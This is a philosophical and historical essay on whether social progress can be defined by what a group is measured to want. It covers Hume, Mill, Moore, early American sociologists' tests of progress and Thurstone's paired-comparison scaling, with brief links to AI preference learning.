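# Defining social progress by what a group is measured to desire, and what this means for AI systems that learn human preferences

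## The proposal, and the gap between what is desired and what is desirable

Social progress is change that makes a society better. People who agree about what has changed in a society often disagree about whether the change was progress, because they hold different values. From the late nineteenth century, some sociologists hoped to avoid this disagreement by making "progress" an empirical term that researchers could apply by observation. They proposed finding out what the members of a group want and calling a change progress if it brings the group closer to that. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers have since worked on versions of this proposal. AI developers now face a related problem. They train systems on records of which answers people prefer, so they also need a measure of what people want that can serve as a target.

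The proposal has three steps:

1. Measure what the members of the group want.
2. Combine their answers into one standard for the group.
3. Call a change progress if it moves the group towards that standard.

### A town with one plot of land

Suppose a town has land and money for one project, and the council asks 1,000 residents to rank a hospital, a park and a factory.

The council has made several decisions before the first ballot comes back. It has decided who belongs to the group. If that means adult residents, it leaves out children, the commuters who would work in the factory, and the village downstream of it. The council has also picked the three options and how to describe them, asking about "a hospital" rather than "a hospital and a higher property tax". It has asked for stated preferences, which people report, rather than revealed preferences, which a researcher infers from what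 people do. These can differ, since some people who rank the park first may never visit the park the town already has. Finally, it has asked for a ranking, which records the order of a person's wishes but not their strength, so a man who is desperate for factory work counts the same as one who mildly prefers it.

Now suppose the ballots come out like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
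|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Factory | Park | Hospital |
| 350 | Hospital | Park | Factory |
| 250 | Park | Hospital | Factory |

If the project with the most first choices wins, the town gets a factory. If the council drops the park, which has the fewest first choices, and counts again, the park's 250 votes pass to the hospital, which beats the factory by 600 to 400. If the council compares the projects two at a time, the park wins, beating the factory by 600 to 400 and the hospital by 650 to 350. So the same ballots yield a factory, a hospital or a park, depending on the rule. The council may have good reasons for preferring one rule, but they will come from views about fairness or about whose wishes ought to weigh most, rather than from the ballots.

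The third step requires judgement. Suppose the council settles on the hospital and opens it six years later. By then many residents have moved away, and the newcomers would rather have had the park. Whether the town has moved towards what it wants then depends on which year's wants the council uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held what he called a "common sense" view of progress as the better satisfaction of human desires, accepted that desires and aims keep changing. The same article raises a further difficulty with his favourite example, trade, which improves people's material conditions but arguably does moral harm by widening inequalities of wealth and status. A town that wants both jobs and clean air has a similar problem with its factory, which provides jobs but pollutes the air. Somebody has to weigh the two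 goals to say whether the town is closer overall to what it wants.

### Two claims under one word

Suppose the council has made all these choices and published them. It can then say that the hospital moved the town towards what its adult residents said they wanted in a poll held in a given March and counted in two rounds. This is a descriptive claim. An opponent can challenge it by recounting the ballots or by showing that the pollsters missed the east side of town. Someone can accept it without thinking that hospitals are good or that the residents chose wisely.

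The normative claim is that the hospital made the town better. This follows from the descriptive claim only if we add a premise about value, called a bridge premise, such as "people should get what they want".

A different poll shows why the bridge premise is needed. Suppose most residents want the council to close the existing park to a religious minority, and it does. The town has moved towards what most of its residents wanted, so the descriptive claim is as true as it was for the hospital. Someone can accept this and still say, without contradicting herself, that the town is now a worse place, because she rejects the bridge premise.

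People use the word "progress" both to describe change and to praise it, which makes it easy to miss the step from what is desired to what is desirable. A doctor who speaks of a disease's progress means only that it has advanced, while a minister who speaks of the nation's progress means it as praise. A researcher can define "progress" as only movement towards what a group wants. But that definition alone doesn't justify telling governments that they ought to pursue progress. For that, the researcher must also think that people ought to get what they want, and should say so.

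### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic warning about this kind of step in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that in every system of morality he had come across, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switches without notice to using "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, Hume thought the author should explain how it could follow from statements of an entirely different kind. Philosophers now call the claim that "is" does not entail "ought" Hume's Law, although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the reading of the passage is controversial.

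Even if vice and virtue lie in how people feel, as Hume argued, a survey of those feelings shows only what is the case, not what ought to be. Hume's example was wilful murder. Someone who examines it from every side finds passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but finds no vice until they turn to their own feeling of disapproval. A survey could count how many people share that feeling. But if 70 per cent of a town disapproves of something, that is a fact about the town, and a person who wonders whether to join them still has to make up her mind.

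The American philosopher John Searle disputed Hume's Law, arguing that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay him. Even if Searle is right, his argument would show that a council ought to build what a poll favoured only if the council had promised beforehand to do so. The obligation would then come from the promise, and residents' merely wanting a hospital does not involve one.

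### Mill's argument from desire

One could defend the bridge premise by arguing that people's wanting a thing is evidence that it is good, or by defining "good" as what people want, which would make the premise true by definition. John Stuart Mill made the argument from evidence in *Utilitarianism* (1863), but his best-known critic accused him of relying on the definition.

Mill argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He admitted that nobody can prove this in the ordinary sense. We prove that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but we cannot do the same for something we value as an end. Mill appealed instead to experience. He thought that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it.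 Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to all of them taken together.

Many critics have attacked that last step, because everyone can want his own happiness without anyone wanting everybody's. Mill answered in a letter, which the introductory essay *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985) quotes from his collected works. He had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good. This claim about adding up goods gives the council little help with adding up wishes. Some residents want a hospital on the plot, others a park and others a factory, and the council can't combine those wishes into one thing to build.

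The standard objection, however, is to the word "desirable". The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made it in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means able to be seen, so the fact that people see a thing does prove it visible. But "desirable" means what people ought to desire, or what deserves their desire, just as "detestable" means what deserves to be detested. The fact that people desire a thing proves only that they can desire it. Moore added that some desires are bad, and that Mill himself wrote of better and nobler objects of desire, which makes little sense if anything people desire is good simply because they desire it.

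### Desire as evidence

Moore is right that "desirable" means "ought to be desired", whereas "visible" means "able to be seen". Westacott (1994), in *Some objections to an objectivist conception of intrinsic value*, defends Mill but calls his comparison with visibility a poor one. But Mill called desire "evidence", and he had just denied that he could offer proof. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will* reads him as appealing to reflective practice, not as deducing "desirable" from "desired". *Mill's Utilitarianism* adds that he devoted an essay, "Nature", to attacking the idea that what is the case determines what ought to be. On this charitable reading, people's desire for something is a fallible reason to believe that it is desirable, just as a witness's statement that a car was red is a fallible reason to believe that it was.

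Westacott defends treating desire as evidence of value by asking what else could be evidence. If there are no criteria for telling which things are valuable in themselves, nobody can know that anything is valuable, and any match between what is valuable and what people value would be a mysterious coincidence. If there are criteria, they must involve people's desires and their beliefs about value, because it is hard to see what else they would involve. Westacott points out that Moore did much the same thing. Moore's method was to imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether it would be good, which in practice meant consulting his own values.

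This argument seems to me to establish that what people value is relevant, but it doesn't settle how much weight a wish should have. It also covers more than the council collected, because a smoker can want a cigarette and think the habit worthless, and a poll of wants would record only the craving.

*Mill's Utilitarianism* raises the harder problem that people often want a thing because they already believe it would be good. They will want it whether or not the belief is correct, so their desire cannot show that the belief is correct. If the residents want a hospital because they think it would do the town good, their desire indicates what they think, and the council still has to find out whether they are right.

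Mill's own restrictions matter even more for the proposal, because Mill, read charitably, would set aside most of the council's ballots. As the essay reconstructs them, desire is evidence only about what is desirable for its own sake. Whether a thing is desirable as a means depends on its effects, however many people want it. Most people want a hospital for the sake of health and a factory for the sake of wages, so on Mill's view the case for either depends on its effects, which doctors and accountants may be better placed to estimate than voters. A preference between two things also counts as evidence only if the person has experienced both and was gladder at one than at the other. Few people in a town that has never had a hospital or a factory could meet that condition.

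### Moore's open question

Defining "better" as "closer to what people want" would remove these difficulties, because the council could then move from its poll to the normative claim without assuming anything about value. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued against every definition of this kind with what philosophers call the open question argument.

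Moore tested definitions of "good" by asking whether the thing they describe is good. If a definition were correct, the question would be pointless, like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. He tried this on a fairly sophisticated definition, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. If we desire to desire some thing, A, we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and we understand the question perfectly well. If the definition were right, the question would have to mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. Moore allowed that what we desire to desire might in fact always be good, but he argued that anyone who can doubt this has two different notions in mind.

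In the council's case, too, someone at a public meeting could ask, "The hospital brought the town closer to what its residents wanted, but did it make the town better?" and people would argue about the answer.

One reply is that a definition can be correct without being obvious. A child can tell circles from ovals for years before she learns that a circle is the set of points in a plane at an equal distance from a centre. Until then, it is an open question for her whether all the points on a circle are equally far from the middle, even though the definition is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) connects this reply with the paradox of analysis. If a correct analysis only repeated what we already knew, no analysis could teach us anything. So if some analyses are worth having, we must be able to use concepts whose content we do not fully see,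 and "good" could be one of them. Moore's defenders answer that people who accept a correct analysis come to see that it only spells out what they meant. This doesn't happen with "good". Even people who agree that only pleasure is good still regard that claim as open to dispute.

Since the 1970s critics have also drawn a comparison with chemistry. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts, and it took experiments to show that they refer to the same stuff. Goodness, the critics argue, might likewise be identical with some natural property, even if thinking about the word could never reveal it. Some philosophers reply that our idea of water leaves something for science to discover, because we think of water as whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. They argue that being good is not a matter of being whatever plays some such role, so our idea of goodness leaves no similar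 discovery to be made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Moore reports that philosophers are far from a consensus on the argument.

If these replies succeed, they show only that being good could turn out to be the same thing as being wanted. Supporters of the proposal would still have to show that it is, as chemists showed that water is H2O. Even a careful survey cannot show this, because it measures only what people want and provides no separate measure of what is good for comparison.

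### The case for asking people

The proposal's appeal is clearest from the record of the alternative, which is to judge societies by a standard other than what their members desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on progress, Enlightenment writers took freedom as the single standard for all civilisations and judged societies organised around honour or loyalty to be backward, and this ideal of progress helped to rationalise colonialism. The philosopher Dale Jamieson starts more cautiously, from cases that he thinks any plausible index must count as moral progress, including the abolition of slavery, the reduction of poverty and respect for animals, but he concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time.

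Asking the people affected replaces the theorist's judgment with theirs. They know things about their own lives that the theorist doesn't, they have to live with the result, and they can say when the theorist is wrong. The pragmatist philosopher Philip Kitcher uses a demanding version of this idea in his account of moral progress. He holds that a solution is justified if everyone it affects would endorse it in a discussion with full information and mutual sympathy. This standard differs from a poll because it concerns what people would want under better conditions, not what they want now.

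How far this attraction supports the normative claim depends on the bridge premise one draws from it. A modest premise is that people's wanting a thing counts in its favour. This is easy to accept for the hospital, and it allows that, in the case of the closed park, the wrong done to the minority outweighs the wish of the majority. But other things may count against a change that moves a group towards what it wants, so the modest premise does not show that every such change is progress. The proposal needs the much stronger premise that moving towards what the group wants always makes a society better, and the closed park is a counterexample. A supporter could repair this premise by leaving out wishes to exclude or harm other people, but would then be deciding which wishes deserve to count, which is the kind of judgment the sociologists had hoped to avoid.

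## Sociologists look for a standard of progress, 1880s to 1930

Sociologists took the idea of progress from the philosophy of history, as Park and Burgess (1921) wrote in their textbook, *Introduction to the Science of Sociology*. Philosophers of history had looked for a single direction in the whole human past. The Marquis de Condorcet found it in growing equality between nations and among each nation's citizens, and in the perfecting of human faculties. Auguste Comte, who named sociology, pointed to several signs of progress, including growing order and fuller satisfaction of wants even as populations rose.

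George Vincent's survey *The Development of Sociology* listed social progress among the discipline's seven main problems. Todd (1918), in *Theories of Social Progress*, wrote that sociologists since Comte had generally agreed that only a workable theory of progress could justify having a science of society. Such a theory required a way to tell progress from mere change.

### Spencer's test

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer defined progress without reference to human wishes or interests. In an essay that Park and Burgess reprint, he complained that people call a change progress only because it tends to make them happier. He compared this to calling the Earth's geological changes progress because they made the planet fit for human beings. He took his own standard from embryology. An egg or a seed starts out uniform and becomes, by repeated differentiation, an organism with many unlike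 parts. Spencer held that societies, governments, industries, languages and arts all develop in the same way, and that this movement from the uniform to the varied is progress.

A researcher could apply this test without asking anyone what they want, for example by counting the occupations in a town every ten years, but a longer list of occupations doesn't show that anybody is better off. Todd gave the example of a biologist who injects a guinea pig with poison. The animal produces a litter of degenerate young, and the biologist records that certain structures have broken down. To call this a decline, he has to bring in an idea from outside his science, because one guinea pig is better than another only for some purpose, such as the experimenter's. Todd concluded that progress is evolution "measured by an assumed standard of human values". On that view, sociologists had to say which values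 they meant.

### Ward's happiness and Small's six desires

Lester Ward, a government palaeobotanist who became the first president of the American Sociological Society, chose happiness as the standard. In his first major book on sociology, in 1883, he treated happiness as the ultimate end of everything people do and progress as the main means to it. In his account, education gives people knowledge, knowledge changes their opinions, their opinions change what they do, and what they do brings progress and then happiness. In *Applied Sociology*, Ward (1906) still distinguished progress from evolution and discussed how progress related to happiness. Todd reports that Ward also distinguished achievement from improvement, and made an increase in happiness the test of improvement.

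Ward's other theme was control over nature. He defined civilisation as arranging natural objects so that natural forces work to human advantage, as when a miller puts a wheel in a stream. The two themes fit together only if control over nature makes people happier, and Todd doubted that it always did. He thought people who had worked in the old household industries were probably no less happy than the factory workers who replaced them, but he couldn't be sure because nobody had measured the happiness of either group.

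Happiness also differs from getting what one wants, the standard this proposal needs. A man may want a promotion for years, get it, and be no happier. His promotion would count as an improvement on a desire test but not on Ward's test of happiness.

Albion Small, who headed the sociology department at Chicago, came closer to a desire test. In *Premises of Practical Sociology* (1904) he sorted human desires into six kinds (health, wealth, sociability, knowledge, beauty and rightness) and judged progress by how well they were satisfied. This standard gives a researcher six things to look for, and it is broader than Ward's control over nature because a town can grow rich from its mills while its people become sicker and lonelier.

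In his thesis, *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916), Burgess contrasts Ward's and Small's views of spiritual progress. He quotes Ward as calling the spiritual side of civilisation a delicate flower that blooms wherever there is enough material prosperity and needs no special care. Small replied that Ward had overlooked the enormous labour that people put into spiritual progress after they have the material means. He called Ward's theory a "drop-a-nickel-in-the-slot conception" of society, in which information goes in at one end and happiness comes out at the other. Burgess adds that Ward did not always hold the view Small was attacking. Sociologists could measure material prosperity alone if Ward was right that spiritual progress would follow from it, but they had to measure spiritual progress separately if Small was right.

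Someone using Small's list still has to weigh the mill town's wealth against its health, just as the council had to weigh jobs against clean air. The desire for rightness raises a new difficulty. A woman who wants to treat her servants justly would be dismayed to learn that she had only thought she was doing so, because she wants to treat them justly in fact. An observer therefore can't tell whether her desire has been satisfied without judging what justice requires, and the appeal to desires was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. If the observer instead counted her as satisfied whenever she felt she had acted rightly, a slaveholder who felt he had done nothing wrong would also count as fully satisfying his desire for rightness.

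### Todd and Hertzler ask for objective tests

Neither happiness nor the six desires had a specified method of measurement, and by 1918 Todd was arguing that a science of society must aim at a series of objective tests. He had collected dozens of definitions of progress from historians, economists, politicians and churchmen, and he examined the most common tests one by one.

Some of them produced figures. Records from Geneva, for example, showed life expectancy rising from 21.2 years in the sixteenth century to 39.7 in the nineteenth. Todd accepted that people were living longer, but he denied that a "pasteurized, sanitized society" was necessarily a progressive one. He found population growth harder to judge, and asked whether a country has more well-being if it has many people who each have a little or fewer people who each have much more. Census data can supply both the total and the average,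 but can't establish which one to care about.

On wealth, Todd wanted to know whose prosperity was rising. He asked whether progress could mean bettering an educated elite at the expense of workers, or workers at the expense of employers, and he answered, "Manifestly, no." His answer came from a requirement that progress be fair to every class, not from his data. Someone who thought that advances in art and science were worth the labourers' misery could accept all of Todd's statistics and still disagree.

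In *Social Progress*, Hertzler (1928) pressed the same demand further, rejecting happiness as a test because it is indefinite, variable and subjective, and no two people have the same conception of it. He also criticized five measurable signs of progress proposed by the statistician Walter Willcox: a growing population, longer lives, a more uniform people, more literacy and a healthy family life, as shown by the divorce rate. Hertzler answered that a growing population may be overcrowded, a uniform one may be stagnant, and newly literate people may read only trashy newspapers. He added that a higher divorce rate may be a sign that women are becoming freer, not that families are decaying.

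Hertzler's own goal was self-fulfilment, the fullest possible development of each person's abilities, and he valued good institutions as a means to it. He drew up tests of progress for eleven departments of life, from morals to recreation. A few, such as lower infant mortality, can be checked by counting. Many others, such as "sane and equitable taxation", "sane sex attitudes" and the wise direction of migration, depend on the very judgement they are meant to help a researcher make. A researcher who wants to know whether taxation has become saner must first decide what sane taxation is, and a banker and a miner may well decide differently.

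Hertzler knew that people would disagree, so he had to say who should choose the tests. The English writer Walter Bagehot had proposed calling progress "verifiable" if ninety-nine hundredths of mankind would admit it. Hertzler thought it impossible to get that many people even interested in the question. He turned instead to "specialized minorities": economists with a long perspective for economic progress, practical ethicists for morals, and socially minded geneticists and eugenists for biology. He suggested that two per cent of people may determine what progress is, that about half may be enough to start a reform, and that the largest possible majority must then understand and accept it if progress is to continue. His signs of intellectual progress include growing confidence in the expert and the elite, so greater public trust in the people who set the tests would itself count as progress.

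A geneticist knows more than a voter about which diseases run in families, so it makes sense to consult her about what a policy will do. But she has no special authority over whether the result is worth having. The biological tests of progress show how much can go wrong when people confuse these two questions. Hertzler wrote that progress meant, among other things, producing better grades of human beings through "the elimination of the unfit", and his book treats sterilisation and segregation as parts of a eugenic programme. A year before he published it, the United States Supreme Court had upheld compulsory sterilisation. Nobody proposed to find out what the people whom doctors classed as unfit wanted, though a poll, whatever its faults, would have counted them.

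The experts also disagreed. In 1912, Dellepiane published a long list of signs of progress in a French sociological review, and Todd reproduces it. One sign is a decline in "Malthusian practices", meaning limiting births. Hertzler's list, published sixteen years later, includes voluntary parenthood as a sign of progress.

In his exercises for students, Hertzler asks whether the "plain man" must be consulted in setting every progressive goal. In his chapter on criteria he answers no, at least for choosing the tests. His view conflicts with the proposal to define progress by what a group desires. He wanted progress to be objective, meaning free of anyone's prejudices, and he saw popular desires as one of the main sources of prejudice. A desire test is objective in a different sense, because two researchers can count people's subjective wishes in the same way and get the same result.

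### Progress for whom?

Edward Ross, whose seminar at Wisconsin inspired Hertzler's book, had already given a reason to doubt that any test of progress could give one answer for a whole society. In "Moot Points in Sociology" (1904) he argued that the same change can be progress for one sex, class or race and regress for another. For example, if the divorce rate rises because new laws make it easier for wives to leave, women who want to go gain something that their husbands may lose.

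Ellsworth Faris, another American sociologist, illustrated the objection in a then unpublished paper that Park and Burgess quote at length. He thought one could prove that the world had become more complex, but hardly that it had become better. He wrote that the previous two hundred years had not been a time of marked progress from the standpoint of the Turks, but obviously had been from the standpoint of their enemies. The Ottoman Empire had lost territory in war after war over that period, so the two sides could agree about how the borders had moved and still disagree about whether that was progress.

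Park and Burgess attributed the difficulty to conflicts of value. A new plough is progress if it does its work better than the old one, and so is a new six-inch gun. People who deny that the gun is "real" progress do so because they deny that war is necessary. For anyone who accepts that war is necessary, every better gun counts as progress, at least in that field. Park and Burgess concluded that progress is easier to recognise where social values do not conflict. As examples, they quoted a list of recent improvements in American cities, including paved streets, school nurses, milk stations, playgrounds and campaigns against flies.

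When different groups wanted different things, this objection defeats any claim that a change was progress without saying for whom. It is much weaker against a claim that names the group. When the price of wheat rises, farmers who sell it gain and families who buy bread lose, and an economist can report both effects without contradicting herself. In the same way, "the loss of the Balkans moved the Ottoman government away from what it wanted" and "it moved the Serbian government towards what it wanted" are both descriptive claims that evidence could support or undermine. Park and Burgess come close to this in their own definition. They follow the sociologist Charles Cooley in holding that a value is always a value to something, such as a person, a group or an institution, and they say that a change which makes it easier for such a thing to live "may be said to represent progress".

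Members of a named group may still want different things. The Turks did, and Ross's point about sexes and classes applies inside every nation. A researcher can divide "the Turks" into landlords and tenants, and the tenants into men and women, and may find a conflict at each stage. Unless she keeps dividing until nobody disagrees, which may leave her with groups of one, she needs a rule for combining the wishes of people who disagree.

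Anyone who defines progress by what a group desires also has to say when the desire is measured. Hertzler thought that the standard of progress would differ for every people and every age, and that what is progressive today may be reactionary tomorrow. His example was the American prohibition movement, an ideal that began with a minority and was growing into a consensus, and he took arrests for drunkenness as a sign of the public's rising ideals. The United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, five years after his book came out. If ratifying an amendment shows what a country wants, the ban was progress by what Americans wanted in 1919, but keeping it would have moved them away from what they wanted by 1933.

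Park and Burgess suggest that people may believe in progress partly because the survivors always write the history. A page later they remark that the advance of civilisation had exterminated most of what they called the primitive races. A survey taken afterwards would find widespread satisfaction with the outcome, because the people who had most reason to object were dead. To account for them, a judgement of progress relative to a group must specify the group as it was before the change.

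A government also can't decide what to do from a list of relative verdicts alone. Suppose that a new railway moves merchants towards what they want and moves the farmers on its route away from what they want. Even if both claims are accurate, a minister deciding whether to build it still needs a view about how much each group's wishes should count. Todd supplied such a view when he ruled out gains for one class at another's expense. Hertzler supplied a stricter one when he required that each test represent higher worth from some point of view and lower worth from none. If "point of view" includes the views of different people, almost nothing on his own list meets this requirement. For example, he counts the disappearance of plutocracy as economic progress, but it is a loss from the point of view of plutocrats.

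### The missing survival test

Ross's second complaint was that sociology has nothing like biology's test of survival. A biologist who wants to know whether longer legs are an advantage to a hare can check whether long-legged hares leave more descendants. The answer doesn't depend on what hares want or ought to value. A sociologist has no comparable fact by which to judge whether an easier divorce law or a weaker church is an advance.

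Some of Ross's contemporaries tried to fill the gap. According to Todd, the economist Thomas Carver held that one of the many moral codes people have lived by is demonstrably right, and that selection has picked it out. Todd asked how Carver could be sure that selection had finished and the right code had been found. A deeper fault in Carver's argument is that a code's survival shows only that it is good at lasting. People who lived under a gentle code may have had good reason to prefer it to the harsh military code that outlasted it, even knowing that the gentle code would not last.

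Ross, in a definition that Todd quotes, called progress "better adaptation to given conditions". Todd replied that people make many of their conditions rather than simply accepting them. In dry country, for example, they dig wells instead of getting used to thirst. He thought that discontent with present conditions first set people moving, and that a society perfectly adapted to its conditions would be dead.

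Ross's complaint therefore applies to anyone who hopes to identify progress from the facts without consulting human values. It does not apply to defining progress by what a group wants, and if anything it helps explain why sociologists found that idea attractive. A researcher can investigate what a group wants, just as a biologist can investigate what helps hares survive. The difference is that a biologist who says a trait aids survival does not usually go on to say that the species ought to have it.

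### Weber and Wallis on what research can settle

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished studying values from endorsing them more sharply than any of the Americans. He asked researchers to become aware of their own values and to keep value judgments out of their findings. They could still study what people value, as they might study what people eat, and they could let their own values guide their choice of topic.

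For example, a researcher might study Prohibition because drunkenness troubles her. She can find out how many people favour the ban, what they hope to get from it, whether it reduces drinking, what it costs to enforce, and whether it enriches smugglers. She may even show its supporters that they can't fully enforce the ban without invading the family privacy they also prize. On Weber's view, she cannot show as a scientist that sobriety is worth more than privacy. Her readers have to decide that for themselves, and so does she when she votes.

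Hertzler took almost the opposite position. He called progress essentially an ethical problem, and inferred that a thoroughly scientific treatment of it must have definite ethical norms. Weber's view allows part of this, because a researcher can adopt a norm, state it openly, and measure how closely a society meets it. But Hertzler also wanted standards that would "receive the approval of social science", and Weber would deny that social science can approve ethical standards. I think Weber is right, for Hume's reason. Two people could accept every finding in the Prohibition study and still vote on different sides.

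Even the choice to count arrests for drunkenness, and not evenings spent happily in bars, favours one side, so a study may never be as neutral as Weber asks. But a critic can point this out and count the evenings, and readers can then compare the two sets of figures. Weber's demand that researchers know their own values makes such corrections easier, even if no one meets it completely.

Weber's position is therefore compatible with the proposal's descriptive claim, but a sociologist who also makes the normative claim has to present the bridge premise as her own conviction, not as a finding.

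In 1930 the anthropologist Wilson Wallis reached a similar limit by analysing the word "progress". He thought that progress has two parts, doing something more easily or efficiently and doing something desirable. Efficiency is easier to test, since an engineer can show that one gun fires faster than another and uses less powder. Desirability is harder, Wallis wrote, because what people desire may not be desirable, and what they want may not meet any actual need. Moore had made the first of these points against Mill, as a point about the meaning of "desirable". Wallis added a practical problem, that whether a thing is desirable depends on its consequences, and on their consequences, without end. The final test would be what is desirable all things considered, but nobody can consider all things, so nobody can know what is most desirable.

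He still thought people could sometimes discover, with some risk of error, which of two things was more desirable. This position is reasonable, since a town does not need to know the best possible water supply to know that a new reservoir is better than a well contaminated with typhoid. Comparisons become less reliable as the consequences of a change spread. Park and Burgess quote a writer who thought the aeroplane had not increased human welfare in any respect and had made war far more horrible. He was judging an invention less than twenty years old, and could not weigh uses that nobody had yet found for it.

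### From progress to control

Faris thought the idea of progress was already giving way to one he called control. In his account, people had once believed in fate, then in divine providence, and then in a world that naturally moved towards perfection. Now they were coming to treat poverty, disease, crime, vice, intemperance and war as separate problems, each needing its own solution, with no guarantee of success. Faris thought people would find this outlook as stirring as their ancestors had found the belief in progress, because it left the future for them to make.

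Todd suggested "control" as a clearer name for changing circumstances to suit human needs, and a heading in Hertzler's book describes progress as mainly a problem of control. Park and Burgess accepted much of this idea. They wrote that in practice progress is "a number of special tasks", and that reformers in each field have fairly definite ideas of what is desirable, but nobody has such an idea of progress in general.

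Breaking progress up this way avoids some of the earlier difficulties. Turks and their enemies both want to avoid typhoid, and a health officer who wants to reduce deaths from it doesn't need a theory of history. She can count the deaths each year to see whether her new sewers are working.

But separate successes need not add up to a better society. Park and Burgess say that "progress at retail does not insure progress at wholesale", and give the example of cities. People improve their own lives by building houses and founding communities, but eventually they have a great city with problems of health and family life that villages never had. Somebody must then compare the gains with the losses, which requires the general judgment that working on separate tasks was meant to avoid.

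People also rely on their values when they decide what counts as a problem. Faris listed intemperance alongside disease. Most people with typhoid want to be rid of it, but many drinkers in 1921 saw the ban on alcohol, not their drinking, as a serious problem. Burgess had made a similar point when he traced English society from kinship groups through villages and guilds to factories. He argued that what counted as a well-socialised person depended on the group's situation, and that whether people had improved along the way depended largely on one's definitions.

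A reformer who wants to work on the problems that people themselves recognise has to find out what those problems are. Park and Burgess credit the philosopher John Dewey with such a programme, in which social science would discover "the needs and capacities of collective human nature" in actual groups. For one part of this work, Todd borrowed a suggestion from the sociologist Franklin Giddings that every adult American write down truthfully how they spent each minute for a month or a year. A magazine had guessed in 1913 that the nation's great interests were the stock ticker, women's clothes, baseball bulletins, the movies, bridge, the turkey trot, the funny pages and prize fights. Todd remarked that perhaps nobody would dispute the list, since nobody had the facts. He wanted the diaries in order to learn how much time and energy Americans had left over for progress, rather than what they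 thought worth pursuing.

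## Values become something to measure, 1920s to 1960s

In the early 1930s the sociologist George Lundberg and his co-workers at Columbia University collected diaries much like the ones Giddings had wanted. They were studying leisure in Westchester County, just outside New York City, and persuaded about 2,400 people to record what they did for one to seven days. William Catton, a later colleague of Lundberg's, describes the study in an essay in *The Behavioral Sciences* (de Grazia, Handy and colleagues, 1968), a volume in Lundberg's memory. The team also asked members of parent-teacher associations what they would do with an extra $1,000 a year, or with two more hours a day.

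Diaries show how people spend their time, which is a poor guide to what they value, since a man may spend two hours a day on a commuter train without liking it. The question about spare money and hours is a better guide, but counting the answers shows only how many people want a tennis court, not how much more they want it than a library.

Other researchers had already asked people to rank things. *Group Estimates of Frequency of Misconduct* describes how students ranked sixteen kinds of misconduct anonymously in the first week of a course, so that their teacher's views would not influence them. The article uses the rankings of 258 men and 312 women to study how common they thought each practice was, and the same list was also used to study how bad they thought it was. *Methods For Measuring Attitudes* credits the sociologist Emory Bogardus with first using ranking to measure attitudes, in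 his test of the "social distance" people felt from other groups. These rankings, like the council's ballots, recorded the order of the items but not how far apart they were.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone found a way to calculate distances on a scale from simple choices. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* and related papers that he took up attitudes after working on the measurement of sensations. He had learned that Floyd Allport was arranging statements on disputed issues from one extreme to the other, and he wanted to give such a list a defensible unit of measurement. When he published "Attitudes Can Be Measured" in 1928, some of his colleagues in the humanities shuddered at the idea.

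His standard example was handwriting. If a researcher asks people how good a specimen is, one person may call it superb where another, who likes it just as much, calls it quite nice. Thurstone avoided the problem by showing people two specimens and asking only which was better. His method then has four steps:

1. The researcher presents the items in pairs and records what share of the judgments favour each item over each other item.
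2. Thurstone assumed that the same item strikes a person somewhat differently on different occasions, so that each item has a spread of felt values. He took this spread to follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The middle of the curve is the item's scale value, and an ambiguous item has a wider curve than a clear one.
3. In each comparison, the person picks whichever item feels better at that moment. If two curves coincide, each item wins half the time. The further apart they lie, the more often the higher one wins.
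4. The researcher works backwards from how often an item wins to how far apart the two scale values must be.

In symbols, let S(A) and S(B) be the scale values of two offences, and let σ be the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the difference between their felt seriousness. The law of comparative judgment is then

S(A) − S(B) = z × σ

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed share under the normal curve. If 84 per cent of judgments make A more serious than B, z is about 1, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. A therefore lies about one standard deviation of the difference above B. This unit is larger than the spread of either offence alone. If the two spreads are equal and independent, the difference between them varies about 1.4 times as much as either, so A lies about 1.4 single-offence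 spreads above B.

A strength of this method is that the data can show when it fails. Suppose B is judged more serious than a third offence, C, 69 per cent of the time. That puts B half a unit above C. If the unit is the same for every pair, A, which is one unit above B, should be one and a half units above C. The model then predicts that A will be judged more serious than C 93 per cent of the time. If the figure is only 60 per cent, the three offences don't fit on one line, perhaps because people are thinking about violence in one pair and dishonesty in another. If it is close to 93 per cent, the researcher has some reason to think that the judgments reflect a single scale of felt seriousness. AI developers now use closely related models to train systems on people's choices between pairs of answers.

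If everybody judges murder more serious than littering, the share is 100 per cent and the formula gives no finite distance, so the researcher has to connect the two through offences about which people differ. The method also can't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Thurstone explained the theory with one person judging the same pair many times, but in his studies of groups, many people each judged it. If 84 per cent of them call A more serious, the distance is the same whether everyone is wavering between the two or 16 per cent are firmly convinced of the opposite, though a government would have more reason to worry about the second case.

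Thurstone saw that the spread of people's feelings could matter as much as the average. He imagined three election candidates who are equally popular on average. Some voters love one of them and others hate him, while nobody feels strongly about the other two. If voters' feelings about the candidates are uncorrelated, about half the voters like the divisive candidate best and vote for him, and the other two get about a quarter of the votes each.

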